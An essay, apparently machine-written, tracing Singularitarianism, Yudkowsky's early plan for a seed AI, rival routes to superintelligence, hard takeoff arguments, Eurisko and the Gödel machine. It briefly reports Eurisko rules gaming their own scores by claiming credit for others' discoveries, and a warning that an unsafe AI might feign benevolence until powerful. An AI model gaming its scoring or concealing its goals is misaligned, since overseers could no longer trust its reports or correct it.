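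The other principles described typical opinions, which a Singularitarian could reject. One was independence, which meant that the last Singularitarian would carry on alone if all the others died. When someone on a mailing list joked that believers should now be called "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky replied that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other Singularitarian. He had no formal authority, but he had written the definition, the principles and the plan of action. Others also contributed. Gordon Worley, for example, edited the *Singularitarian FAQ* for readers who already knew transhumanism, the wider movement to improve human beings through technology.

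Kurzweil loosened the meaning of "Singularitarian" again in 2005. *Singularitarianism* cites a chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". For Kurzweil, a Singularitarian is anyone who understands the singularity and has "reflected on its implications for his or her own life", whether or not they do anything about it. Outsiders understandably confused the two senses, because Kurzweil was also a director of Yudkowsky's institute, as Scientific American reported. The journalist John Horgan recalled in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that a 2008 interview had gone badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

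### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky wanted to hasten the singularity before he had settled on AI as the means. In November 1996, when he was 17, he announced two web pages in *Sites*, a mailing-list message (Yudkowsky, 1996). One offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The other, *Algernon's Law* (1996), was a guide to raising human intelligence by brain surgery, and in it he wrote of a singularity that would depend on "neurohackers". By 1998 he had published a first design for a seed AI.

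In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave a deadline as a main reason for concentrating on AI. He expected nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble things molecule by molecule, to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone. He guessed when nanotechnology, AI and uploading (copying a human brain into a computer) would each arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology a 50 per cent chance by 2012, then moved this to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. Nanotechnology would therefore arrive about ten years before AI, so he planned to finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He presented these dates as deadlines, not as the most likely outcome.

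On these figures, AI was not obviously the nearest route. He also gave 2020 for headbands that link a mind to a computer, and 2015 for adults with brains altered to make them more rational, though it is doubtful whether such people would count as superhuman. AI had the advantage that money and programmers could speed it up. He thought uploading was so far behind, and so hard to accelerate, that it had basically no chance of arriving before nanotechnology.

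At first Eliezer Yudkowsky did not think a small group could build a seed AI, because a true mind, he wrote, was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. So he proposed to start an industry. Volunteers would write the core of an open-source AI system, as they had done with Linux, and it would first be used to help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. Information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a partial saving would attract companies. A tool that understood programs would also be a step towards a program that could improve itself. Eventually a funded team would use the results to write a seed AI, the "Last Program", and run it on rented supercomputers.

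He also planned for opposition. The organisers would keep copies of their work in several countries and be ready to move to Australia or China. If governments banned AI, programmers would contribute anonymously, using encryption. He admitted that the safest path depended on almost nobody outside a technology-loving minority hearing about the singularity or believing in it. If nanotechnology came first, he wanted survival stations in space and a seed AI designed in advance for the enormously fast computers that nanotechnology would make possible.

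Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that the work could start with about $100,000 and that $300,000 would keep it going for three years. In July 2000, he and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He then added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete. He believed that a private research team could develop a seed AI in three stages, probably without any industry, and kept the old plan as a fallback.

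The Institute had no seed AI in 2010, and nobody has one in 2026. The feared nanotechnology has not arrived either, although Yudkowsky gave it a 95 per cent chance of appearing between 2002 and 2020. The discarded part of the plan was the most accurate, since AI became an industry partly by helping programmers, and companies use the resulting tools to build better AI. But large companies did this with neural networks that learn from data, whereas Yudkowsky had expected progress to come mostly from "brilliant coding and architectural design".

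### What the rival routes require

The last column of the table gives Yudkowsky's guesses from the plan.

| Route | What it needs | Length of one round | Who must approve | Date if nobody speeds it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain–computer links | Precise contact with many neurons, and knowledge of what their signals mean | Years per implant; about 20 years if the link must grow with the brain | Medical regulators, ethics committees, patients | 2020 |
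| Drugs, surgery and genetics | Knowledge of which changes help and what they cost the patient | Years per drug trial; 20 years or more for changes made in childhood or earlier | The same bodies, plus parents and often legislators | 2030 for people altered as children |
| Uploading | A detailed scan of a whole brain, a working model of neurons, a very large computer | Possibly days once a first upload runs | The person scanned; the law on experiments with the copy is unsettled | 2040 |
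| Networks that become intelligent | Many connected machines and users, and nobody knows what else | Undefined, since nobody designs the next version | Nobody | None given |
| Seed AI | A program that can improve itself, and a computer able to run it | Minutes for a code change, months for a new trained model | In 2000, only its makers and the owner of the computer | 2020 |

Vinge wrote that a brain-computer link of 100 bits per second would already help stroke victims, and that surgeons might not have to hit exact neurons because people adapt. A connection through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and a web of electrodes in exactly the right places. Even this would only use a path the brain already has. To add new paths, he thought, the electronics might have to be present while the brain formed in the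 embryo, and he suggested trying this in animals. Each such experiment would last as long as the embryo takes to grow up. The computer at the other end of the link could improve much faster, but then most of the progress would be in computers.

In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky described a round of improving mental abilities by surgery. He hypothesized that each emotion switches on particular abilities. Frustration, for instance, might switch on the ability to combine parts into new designs. If so, years of stimulating the right spot in a child's brain would enlarge one ability at the expense of others. The experimenter would record people's brain activity as they solved problems and look for an emotion that produces the same pattern. The experimenter would then put implants in infant, young and adult chimpanzees for a year, and later in children. Yudkowsky wanted informed consent from the children,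 not their parents. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to accept this, and he had no experimental evidence for the link between emotions and abilities.

Changing the genes of embryos also takes a human generation per round. *Biointelligence Explosion* describes a bolder scenario in which "biohackers" repeatedly edit their own genes and grow new brain cells, then use the added intelligence to plan the next edit. If that worked in adults, a round might last only as long as a course of treatment. But nobody has shown that editing genes in an adult brain raises intelligence, and many of the relevant genes probably have most of their effect while the brain is developing.

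Uploading would be difficult and slow to develop, but progress would be fast afterwards. Once a brain runs on a computer, its operators can copy it, speed it up and test changes on a copy, so uploading shares most of the practical advantages of seed AI. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls emulation a "0-to-1 move", because it has to reproduce a whole working brain, whereas the other biological methods modify an existing one. The first upload would also be about as hard to understand as the brain it came from, and if it is a person, testing changes on copies means experimenting on people.

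Networks that wake up on their own are the least useful route for an activist, because nobody knows what would cause it and so there is nothing in particular to fund or test. In 1993, Vinge thought people vastly underestimated the Internet's influence. He was right, but billions of users and devices have since joined it without any sign that it has developed a mind. Its largest contribution to machine intelligence so far has probably been the text that companies use to train language models.

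### Testing the reasons for seed AI

Singularitarians preferred seed AI partly because both people and the AI itself could read and edit its code. Yudkowsky thought source code was the natural environment of AI. Humans have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works pixel by pixel. An AI with a built-in sense for code could be better than people at programming, the skill that self-improvement requires, even while it was worse at everything else.

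This reason holds for programs that people write by hand. The most capable systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Engineers can copy and change these numbers, but they cannot read them as they would a program. In this respect a network is more like a genome. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that researchers can learn which genomes tend to produce more capable brains without learning how to build a brain. Similarly, developers can measure which changes raise a model's scores without knowing quite why. The programs that train and run the networks are still readable, and AI already improves those.

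A stronger reason is the speed of copying and testing. A program can copy itself in minutes, while a person takes about twenty years to grow up. Suppose a round of AI improvement takes six months and a human generation takes 25 years. The AI then gets 50 rounds per human generation, and if each round improves its ability by 4.7 per cent, its ability grows tenfold. To match that, the biological route would need a tenfold gain in a single generation.

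Rapid changes are useful only if somebody can tell which ones are improvements, and testing whether a program has become a better scientist may take far longer than editing it. A long series of edits also gives errors many chances to creep in. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues noted in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) that a self-modifying AI might have to make a million consecutive changes to its code without a catastrophe. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63 per cent. Human enhancement, by contrast, might need only one round, since a single generation of much more intelligent scientists could work for decades and could build an AI.

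The third reason is that software, unlike a brain, can use new hardware immediately. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that if software is what holds AI back, computers may be plentiful by the time somebody writes the right program, which could then run at high speed in many copies from the start. In the plan, Yudkowsky went further and hoped that enough speed might make up for a lack of intelligence, as it had when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. He believed that Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, and so was about a billionth as smart. IBM's figure was about 200 million positions a second, which would change his ratio to a hundred-millionth.

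Later experience supports the reason about hardware, since language models have improved steadily as companies trained them with more computing power. But it undermines Yudkowsky's claim that a small team could build a seed AI, because the more progress depends on hardware, the more it favours whoever can buy the most. He first made that claim in 2000, and it contradicted what he had written a year earlier. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, had once said that it needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". In 1999 Yudkowsky hoped that much of the list was already done, and that another 0.3 Manhattan projects and one person like Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, would be enough. He aspired to be that person. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $20 billion in 2000 dollars, so 0.3 of one is about $6 billion, or twenty thousand times the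 $300,000 for the first three years. He expected to raise more later, but the companies that build the leading models in 2026 spend billions and employ thousands.

The last reason was that the makers of an AI choose its goals, whereas an enhanced human comes with goals that evolution has shaped. Vinge had raised this objection to his own preferred route. He wrote that amplifying the intelligence of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and that millions of years of evolution have made humans see competition as deadly. He thought a creature built from nothing might be more benign. Yudkowsky and colleagues also argued that chosen goals would last. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he does not want people to die. An AI that can foresee the effects of changing itself should likewise keep its goals.

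But the argument about Gandhi applies to bad goals as well as good ones, so the makers must get the goals right at the start. The same paper describes human values as extremely complicated and hidden from introspection, and warns that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful. Makers have even less direct control over the goals of neural networks, which acquire their tendencies in training. An enhanced human at least starts with ordinary human feelings, though these might drift. For this reason, Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that one route to safe AI might begin with emulations of particular people with known motivations.

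Seed AI had the advantage of not needing regulatory approval, which Singularitarians mostly took for granted. In 2000, nobody needed a license to run a new program. But governments could introduce such a requirement at any time, and Yudkowsky's preparations to leave the country suggest that he knew this.

### The case for improving people instead

Vinge argued for intelligence amplification on the grounds that, in humans, "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He thought building on what people already are should be easier than working out what they are and then making machines that are all of that. He also thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. So he recommended work that nobody would need a licence for, such as software that helps groups think, decision aids in which people and the program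 guide each other, and chess tournaments for human-computer teams.

Yudkowsky's answer, years before he had a plan for AI, was Algernon's Law, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. It holds that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". If a single mutation could make people much more intelligent without any drawback, natural selection would probably have spread it already. Any easy improvement that remains should therefore have a drawback, such as the loss of some other ability. Evolution has solved the hard problems of producing a working brain, but it has also used up the easy ways to improve it. A new program has not gone through that process, so its first versions may have many easy improvements left to make.

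The law has several exceptions, some of which Yudkowsky listed himself. An engineer can combine changes that are each harmful alone but work well together, which evolution would take ages to do. Evolution favoured whatever spread genes, but people may happily accept lower fertility, or the loss of some abilities for a large gain in another. Genetics offers a further exception because it need not rely on one major change. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* says researchers can treat the world's population as seven billion natural experiments and look for variants associated with high intelligence. An embryo could then receive many variants that each have a small effect. The page attributes more than 70 per cent of differences in IQ to genes, which is near the top of published estimates, and the variants identified so far explain much less.

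Vinge's comparison also assumes that a machine has to match a person in every respect, whereas a seed AI would need only to be good at designing AI. For some years, the chess teams of a human and a computer could beat a computer alone, but programs then improved so much that the human partner now adds little. If other kinds of work go the same way, amplification by computer will be a passing stage on the way to AI.

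By 2026, AI has advanced faster than human brain enhancement. This supports the Singularitarians' choice of software, though not their choice of a seed AI. Vinge was also partly right, since language models learn from an enormous record of human thought and so build on problems that people have already solved.

The case for amplification has returned, this time on grounds of safety, and its supporters now like that it is slow. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that more intelligent humans would probably reduce the risk of extinction, and cites Yudkowsky, who now recommends amplification as a main way out if people can first delay advanced AI. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* describes the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for seven years and concluded that neither he nor anyone else alive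 was smart enough to solve it. The obvious difficulty, as in 2000, is that amplification takes time. A child born in 2027 will not turn twenty until 2047, and *FAQ*, which defends genetic enhancement, acknowledges as a very common objection that AI may arrive within a decade or two.

### Whether several routes make a singularity likelier

Singularitarians could favor AI even if other routes to the singularity were possible. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blog's copy of an introduction for newcomers, lists AI, brain–computer links, biological augmentation, genetic engineering and brain scanning, and describes them as independent technologies leading toward the same result. Like Vinge, Singularitarians could be more confident in a singularity because there were several routes to it.

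How much several routes improve the chance of success over a single route depends on how independent they are. If four independent routes each have a 30 per cent chance of success by some date, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 per cent. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of an obstacle that blocks all four, and that without it each has an independent 60 per cent chance. Each route still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 49 per cent. If the obstacle alone determined whether each route succeeded, having four routes would give no better chance of success than having one.

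Vinge's routes share obstacles. He said that three of them depend on better computer hardware, and *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), another version of the essay, adds that biology does too, though indirectly. A long stall in hardware would slow all four. The software lag he imagined in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) would hold back AI, uploading and brain links but do less harm to drugs and genetics, so the routes are partly independent. He also considered a catastrophe, and one that destroyed advanced industry would stop all four routes.

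A less visible obstacle, but a more important one for an intelligence explosion, is that extra intelligence may help little in creating still more of it. Every route might then produce minds somewhat above the human level, yet none would lead to an explosion. Pursuing more routes doesn't reduce this risk, because the risk arises only after one has succeeded.

The number of routes also weakens the case for seed AI as the cause. Each additional route makes a singularity more likely, but it adds a way for one to happen without seed AI. The routes may even help each other, as Vinge expected AI and amplification to do, and then it might be hard to say which of them was the cause.

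### The moral case for hurrying

Yudkowsky wrote in the *Principles* that about 150,000 people die every day, and he hoped that a superintelligence would end death, poverty, cruelty and every other evil. At that rate, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see the singularity.

He also made an argument about human survival. Sooner or later, he said, someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and humanity could only choose which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because an intelligence can have a conscience. He thought delay would leave the same choice to a later generation, and that enforcing a delay would push the crucial technologies into secret projects run by rogue states or terrorists.

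He expected nanotechnology to end in war, but he gave several reasons for not trying to slow it. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to worse actors. People who feared AI and hoped for nanotechnology would retaliate, and both sides would lose. Politicians who learned to regulate nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI. AI might also need nanotechnology for its hardware. He did support stopping the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, as with nuclear weapons. His arguments show that a ban could backfire, but not that every delay would, and a delay of a few years would have given him more time to build seed AI before nanotechnology arrived.

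Yudkowsky's own method for choosing between actions does not always favour speed. In the plan, he recommended multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability. He imagined one action with a 50 per cent chance of leading to a singularity and a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanotechnological war, and another with chances of 45 and 20 per cent. If a singularity is worth +1 and war −1, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second is better even though it makes a singularity less likely.

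The same reasoning applies to AI if AI might kill everyone. About six billion people were alive in 2000. Counting only them, and assuming that a good singularity would end all death, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if the delay reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.9 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how much safer an extra year of work would make the AI.

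Yudkowsky had at first seen little to gain from such work. He wrote that he had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical, and in the plan he said that people were in no position to be picky about the kind of singularity they got. In the *Principles*, he allowed that a singularity certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal everyone could share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. By the April 2001 revision, he was writing that the idea of Friendly AI, an AI with deliberately benevolent goals, had made things "a bit more complicated".

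## How a seed AI was supposed to work, and what became of the plan, 2001–2025

The Singularity Institute published its main design for a seed AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, on 18 May 2001. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the fullest account and sets the design within a broader theory of the mind. Most of that paper describes the general intelligence that people would have to build first. The last part assumes that they have succeeded and considers whether such a machine could design a better one, whether the gains would repeat, and how quickly each round of improvement would follow the last.

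### What had to come before self-improvement

Yudkowsky rejected the idea that a seed AI, an AI designed to understand and improve itself, could be a small, simple program that rewrites itself until it becomes intelligent. Such a program would have no intelligence to apply to its own code, so it would never do more than tidy the code up. Recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI, he wrote, "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In February 2002 he guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort, making the AI improve itself another 10 per cent, and making it Friendly, or benevolent by design, the last 10.

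He expected the general intelligence to be complicated. In his view, AI had failed for fifty years because researchers kept looking for a single principle behind intelligence, a habit he called "physics envy". He thought of the human mind as many specialised parts that depend on one another, and sorted them into five levels. The lowest level is code, or neurons in a brain. Above it are the senses, which turn raw data into objects and features. Concepts are patterns drawn from sensory information, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation strings thoughts together to solve a problem. He thought the first versions of these parts could be crude as long as they worked together, since even a very stupid complete mind could help its programmers improve it.

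*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) lists early steps that show how far away a seed AI was. The programmers would first get each part of the AI to work alone, then get all the parts to produce one "choreographed" thought, whose content they had planned in advance. Next they would write a concept such as "three billiard balls" by hand, delete it, and see whether the AI could form it again in a simulated world where the concept was useful. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI some way along this path could learn noughts and crosses. Ordinary programs had played that game perfectly since the 1950s, but he wanted an AI that learned it with general concepts.

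### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky divided any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. In human culture, the improver is the brain and the material is knowledge. Knowledge has grown exponentially because each discovery makes others easier, but the brain has hardly changed in fifty thousand years. In human evolution, language likewise gave natural selection new things to act on but did not improve natural selection itself. Yudkowsky called such processes weakly self-improving. He knew of no example in nature of a strongly self-improving process, in which changes to the material also make the improver more intelligent.

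By this definition, even very fast learning can be weak self-improvement. Scientific American cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games by playing millions against itself. Within days, it could beat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the best human players. Each stronger version gave it a stronger opponent to train against, but engineers had written the training procedure, and AlphaGo Zero never changed it.

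Critics of the distinction reply that people also think with tools such as writing, mathematical notation and computers, which have made them better at discovery. If the improver includes these tools, then people have been improving it for thousands of years, and strong self-improvement differs from weak only in degree. Yudkowsky answered that every discovery still came from the same kind of brain. The dispute depends on why the tools produced only steady growth. If the unchanging brain was the limit, a machine that could change its own equivalent of the brain would do much better, but if discoveries get harder to make, a machine would face the same difficulty.

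Yudkowsky also thought that minds built by evolution could be designed much better. Evolution is good at small adjustments but rarely makes several changes at once that work only in combination. For example, DNA has 64 three-letter codes but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. To give a spare code a new meaning, evolution would have to change every gene that already uses it. A few organisms have reassigned codes, so the barrier is lower than he suggested. Still, human programmers make such coordinated changes every day. He therefore expected an AI that could redesign minds to find large improvements that evolution had missed. These would help the gains continue, but his argument doesn't show how many such improvements exist.

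### One improvement, followed around the loop

In the 2002 design, the parts of the AI's program give it mental abilities. These abilities, together with experience, give it skills, including programming, which it can use to improve the parts of its program.

Suppose the AI spends a fifth of its thinking time recalling concepts. It learns from records of its own thinking that recall is slow, and traces the delay to one search routine. It writes a new routine, tests it on old problems and installs it. If the new routine is 50 per cent faster, the AI as a whole thinks about 7 per cent faster. It is also faster at programming, so it reaches its next improvement sooner.

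Yudkowsky called this change "self-encapsulation". Until then, only human programmers had written the recall routine. Now that the AI writes it too, anything that makes the AI more intelligent may enable it to write a still better version, even if the gain in intelligence comes from the human programmers.

Repeatedly rewriting one part achieves little. A second 50 per cent speed-up of the same routine would make the AI about 5 per cent faster, and a third would add about 3 per cent. Even instant recall would leave it only 25 per cent faster than it was originally, because the rest of its thinking would take as long as before. Yudkowsky therefore expected these secondary effects to be small until the AI had rewritten many of its parts. Even then, speed alone would not be enough. The AI would also need to get better at inventing designs.

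Yudkowsky wanted to give the AI a sense for code, a "codic cortex" that human programmers lack. *Sensory modality for code*, a post on LessWrong, introduces the idea with an example from robot football. A camera above the pitch supplies only a stream of signals, in which a visual system has to find the ball and the robots. A sense for code would similarly find loops, data structures and their purposes in a string of symbols. Yudkowsky hoped it would cover everything from a simplified teaching language to the machine code of the AI's own hardware.

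He cited the optimising compiler as a precedent for an AI that programs better than people before it matches their general ability. An optimising compiler translates programs into machine code and makes them run faster. It does this without understanding what a program is for, and a skilled person can sometimes beat it on a short stretch of code. Programmers still leave the job to compilers because they work quickly and don't get bored.

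A reader of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) objected that an AI in this loop might understand its parts but not the whole, much as people nearly understand how a single neuron works but are far from understanding a brain. Each improvement might also add complexity faster than understanding. The reader conceded that the AI could still build a better successor without understanding itself. Companies make neural networks in much this way, without fully understanding how they work.

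### The stages of development

Yudkowsky described several tracks along which a seed AI would advance. The table summarises the three that concern self-improvement.

| Stage | What the AI can do with code | How far its improvements lead | Its share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed up code without changing the method | A fixed set of routines soon runs out of things to improve | No more help than an ordinary compiler |
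| 2 | Change the method in ways that fit a simple idea of the code's purpose | Each equal gain takes exponentially more computing power | Improves a few parts but does not noticeably speed up the project |
| 3 | Invent and test algorithms, using simple measures of how they help its thinking | Many small improvements are always available, but only the programmers open up new kinds | Does a significant part of the work, while the programmers supply nearly all the creativity |
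| 4 | Invent a new mental process and fit it into the whole mind | Some improvements make it clever enough to see new kinds of improvement | Does the same kind of work as the programmers, who are better or faster at it |

An AI could be at a different stage on each track. For instance, it might be able to invent new algorithms that are no better than the old ones.

In 2002 Yudkowsky thought no existing program could manage even stage 2 of the first track. His test was whether an AI could work out what two differently built versions of the same data structure have in common. Language models have been able to explain this for years, and by 2026 AI systems were also inventing and testing algorithms, as in stage 3. They learned this largely from code and text that people had written, without the hand-designed mind he thought necessary.

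He stopped at stage 4 because AI researchers, embarrassed by past promises, regarded anything beyond it as taboo. The next stages would be an AI as good as its programmers and then one that was better. "Open-ended self-improvement" would follow, in which progress continues without people. By the time the AI has used up the improvements it can see, it has become intelligent enough to see more.

An earlier idea shows how self-improvement can fall short of this. Yudkowsky's 1999 plan included a "self-optimizing compiler", which he credited to a fellow Singularitarian, Dan Clemmensen. An ordinary optimising compiler can already process its own code to produce a faster compiler, but running the faster compiler on that code just produces the same output sooner. Yudkowsky's version would have understood programs much better, but he still expected only a superbly optimised design with a few new tricks,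 unable to do scientific research. He similarly worried that a scheme for AIs around the world to share their discoveries might produce all its interesting results in the first two days.

### How the loop was meant to end in a hard takeoff

In 2001 Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as a rise in intelligence that needs no significant further human input and continues until the AI is well past the human level. He set no time limit, whereas the term now usually means a takeoff of days to months. He thought it would probably begin once the AI could think in a human style but before it matched people overall. For safety, he wanted the programmers to assume that it might begin much earlier, even while the AI's changes to itself were still unintelligent, so they had to finish the work on its goals beforehand. He wrote that he knew how to do many things that should be sufficient for a hard takeoff,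 but did not know which of them were necessary.

Yudkowsky argued that a seed AI's growth need not be exponential. Human knowledge grew exponentially because the intelligence working on it was powerful and stayed constant. A young seed AI would have little intelligence, so its programmers would do nearly all the work, and progress might be slower than exponential. Later, the AI would become more intelligent as it improved itself, and progress might be faster than exponential. He concluded that human history sets neither a minimum rate for the early stages nor a maximum for the later ones.

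Yudkowsky had earlier been more definite. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he predicted a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that would begin below the human level. His reason, given later in the discussion, was that each gain in intelligence either produces enough further gains to keep the process going or does not. Slow improvement would come only from human help or added computing power.

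By 2002 Yudkowsky was comparing the process to a line of dominoes, in which each improvement can trigger others. If each one triggers 0.9 others of the same size on average, a single improvement leads to ten in total, counting the first. At 0.99 the total is a hundred, and at 1 or more the expected total has no limit. A slightly better AI might therefore go from frequent stalls to a takeoff, so slow early progress is weak evidence of slow progress later. But the comparison gives no reason to think that the average will ever reach 1. It could also stay just below 1 for decades while people supplied the improvements needed to keep the process going, and progress would then be fairly steady. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody knew where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go.

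Yudkowsky was more confident that AI would not stay at the human level for long. Humans are the first species intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation, so they are probably near the minimum for doing so, and he thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if they were also near a maximum. Machines also had practical advantages. Over five million years of human evolution, the part of the brain behind the forehead grew sixfold relative to other primates. Computing power, doubling every 18 months, would grow as much in 3.9 years. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while chips perform billions of steps. AIs could also pool their thoughts and skills directly, or use all the hardware for one larger mind. To compare these options, Yudkowsky remarked that six humans have a fair advantage over one human, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

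The argument from coincidence is persuasive for a mind that programmers design from scratch, but weaker for a system that learns from human writing, because such a system may run short of material that teaches superhuman skills as it nears the human level. Yudkowsky was right, however, to see no reason to expect an AI with a human balance of skills. The systems of 2026 are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

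### Eurisko and its stall

In 1999 Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI. Douglas Lenat had developed the program at Stanford University, mostly around 1980. His previous program, AM, explored elementary mathematics with fixed heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as investigating extreme cases. It rediscovered the prime numbers and other basic ideas, then found little more of interest. Lenat concluded that new concepts need new heuristics.

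He therefore stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same form as its other concepts. Each one was a record with separate entries for when to use it, what to do and how well it had worked. One heuristic could then act on another, or on itself. For example, if a heuristic rarely succeeded, another could produce a narrower version to try instead.

In 1981 and 1982, Lenat used Eurisko to win a national tournament of a space-war game in which players design fleets to a fixed budget. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles, and in the first year it arrived at a large fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships that human players had not considered. It also produced designs for computer chips. But Lenat had steered the search by discarding poor results and encouraging good ones, and he gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win.

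Eurisko's improvements to itself soon stopped building on one another. Some of its rules also exploited the scoring. One raised its own value by adding its name to the list of discoverers of other useful rules. Lenat decided that programs of this kind lacked common sense, and he spent the rest of his career on Cyc, an enormous database of everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky later explained that Eurisko stalled because it made its changes blindly or by simple rules, so it never had much intelligence to apply to itself. This explanation agrees with his view that general intelligence has to come first. It also means that we cannot infer from Eurisko whether a more intelligent program would stall.

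In 2002 Yudkowsky acknowledged that Eurisko's results were controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, but he still thought them unprecedented. He was surprised that hardly anyone had reused its methods, even to tune other software. He guessed that this was because the code was not public and the system was too complicated to rebuild in an afternoon. Another possibility is that Eurisko did not work nearly as well without Lenat. Other researchers could not easily check this, because the code turned up in Stanford's public archives only in 2023, after Lenat's death.

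### The Gödel machine

Eurisko could change its own rules easily but had no reliable way to tell whether a change was good. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland, proposed a program that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. LessWrong describes it as a rigorous specification for an AI that improves itself while keeping its original purpose.

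The machine begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and the reward it should maximise. While the problem solver works, another part of the program searches systematically for proofs. When it finds a new program p, together with a proof of the following statement, it installs p:

expected future reward if it installs p now > expected future reward if it keeps the present program

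The present program includes the search for proofs, so the value of keeping it includes better changes that the machine might find later. The machine will not accept a small gain now if the change would prevent a larger one. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof search. Schmidhuber proved that every change it makes is optimal in this sense, given its axioms.

The difficulty is finding the proofs. A simple search tries every possible proof-generating program, beginning with the shortest. There are 2ⁿ candidates of length n bits, so there are roughly 10³⁰ at 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word. At a billion candidates a second, checking them all would take about 40 trillion years. The machine could in principle install a faster search, but it would first have to find the proof for that change with the slow one.

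More computing power would not solve the whole problem, because the value of a change usually depends on facts that nobody can put into axioms. Researchers learn whether a new training method produces a better language model by training one. To prove it in advance, the machine would need an exact description of the data and of the tasks the model would later be given. The machine would also miss some useful changes. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepted that a statement about a good change could be one of these unprovable statements.

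A further obstacle arises when the AI replaces its own proof system. In 2013 Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff analysed an AI that builds a successor which also acts only on proofs. The AI could approve the successor without checking each of its future actions if it could prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove such a general statement about itself. In the simplest designs, an AI can therefore trust only successors with weaker proof systems than its own, so each generation would be weaker than the last. Such an AI might safely rewrite itself once, but it could not continue through the long series of rewrites that repeated self-improvement requires.

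Nobody has built a Gödel machine that makes substantial improvements to itself. Later self-modifying agents based on language models test their changes instead of proving that they are beneficial. This makes good changes much easier to find, but no longer guarantees that each change is an improvement.

### The forecast that failed

In January 2001 a correspondent on the Extropians list noted that Yudkowsky's date for the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still extended to 2020 but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. His main reason was that he had worked out how to build a seed AI himself, on a cluster of ordinary computers.

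He had also lowered his estimate of the computing power required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He argued that the brain needs so many neurons mainly to make up for their slowness, so a fast chip could do the same work with far less computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, this change alone brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years. He added that nanotechnology and, to a lesser extent, commercial AI had moved faster than he expected. His remaining reason was that he had begun to ask how soon he needed to do things to get them done before the singularity, which was useful for planning but was no evidence that it would come sooner.

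The Institute similarly estimated that its final-stage AI would surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010", though this was only a guess and depended heavily on funding. Nobody had built a seed AI by 2020, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) counts the forecast as a clear miss. The Institute had also begun a new programming language, Flare, and predicted in its documentation that Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel, who had only skimmed or partly read the design papers, found no clear use for the Institute's technical work in later AI development.

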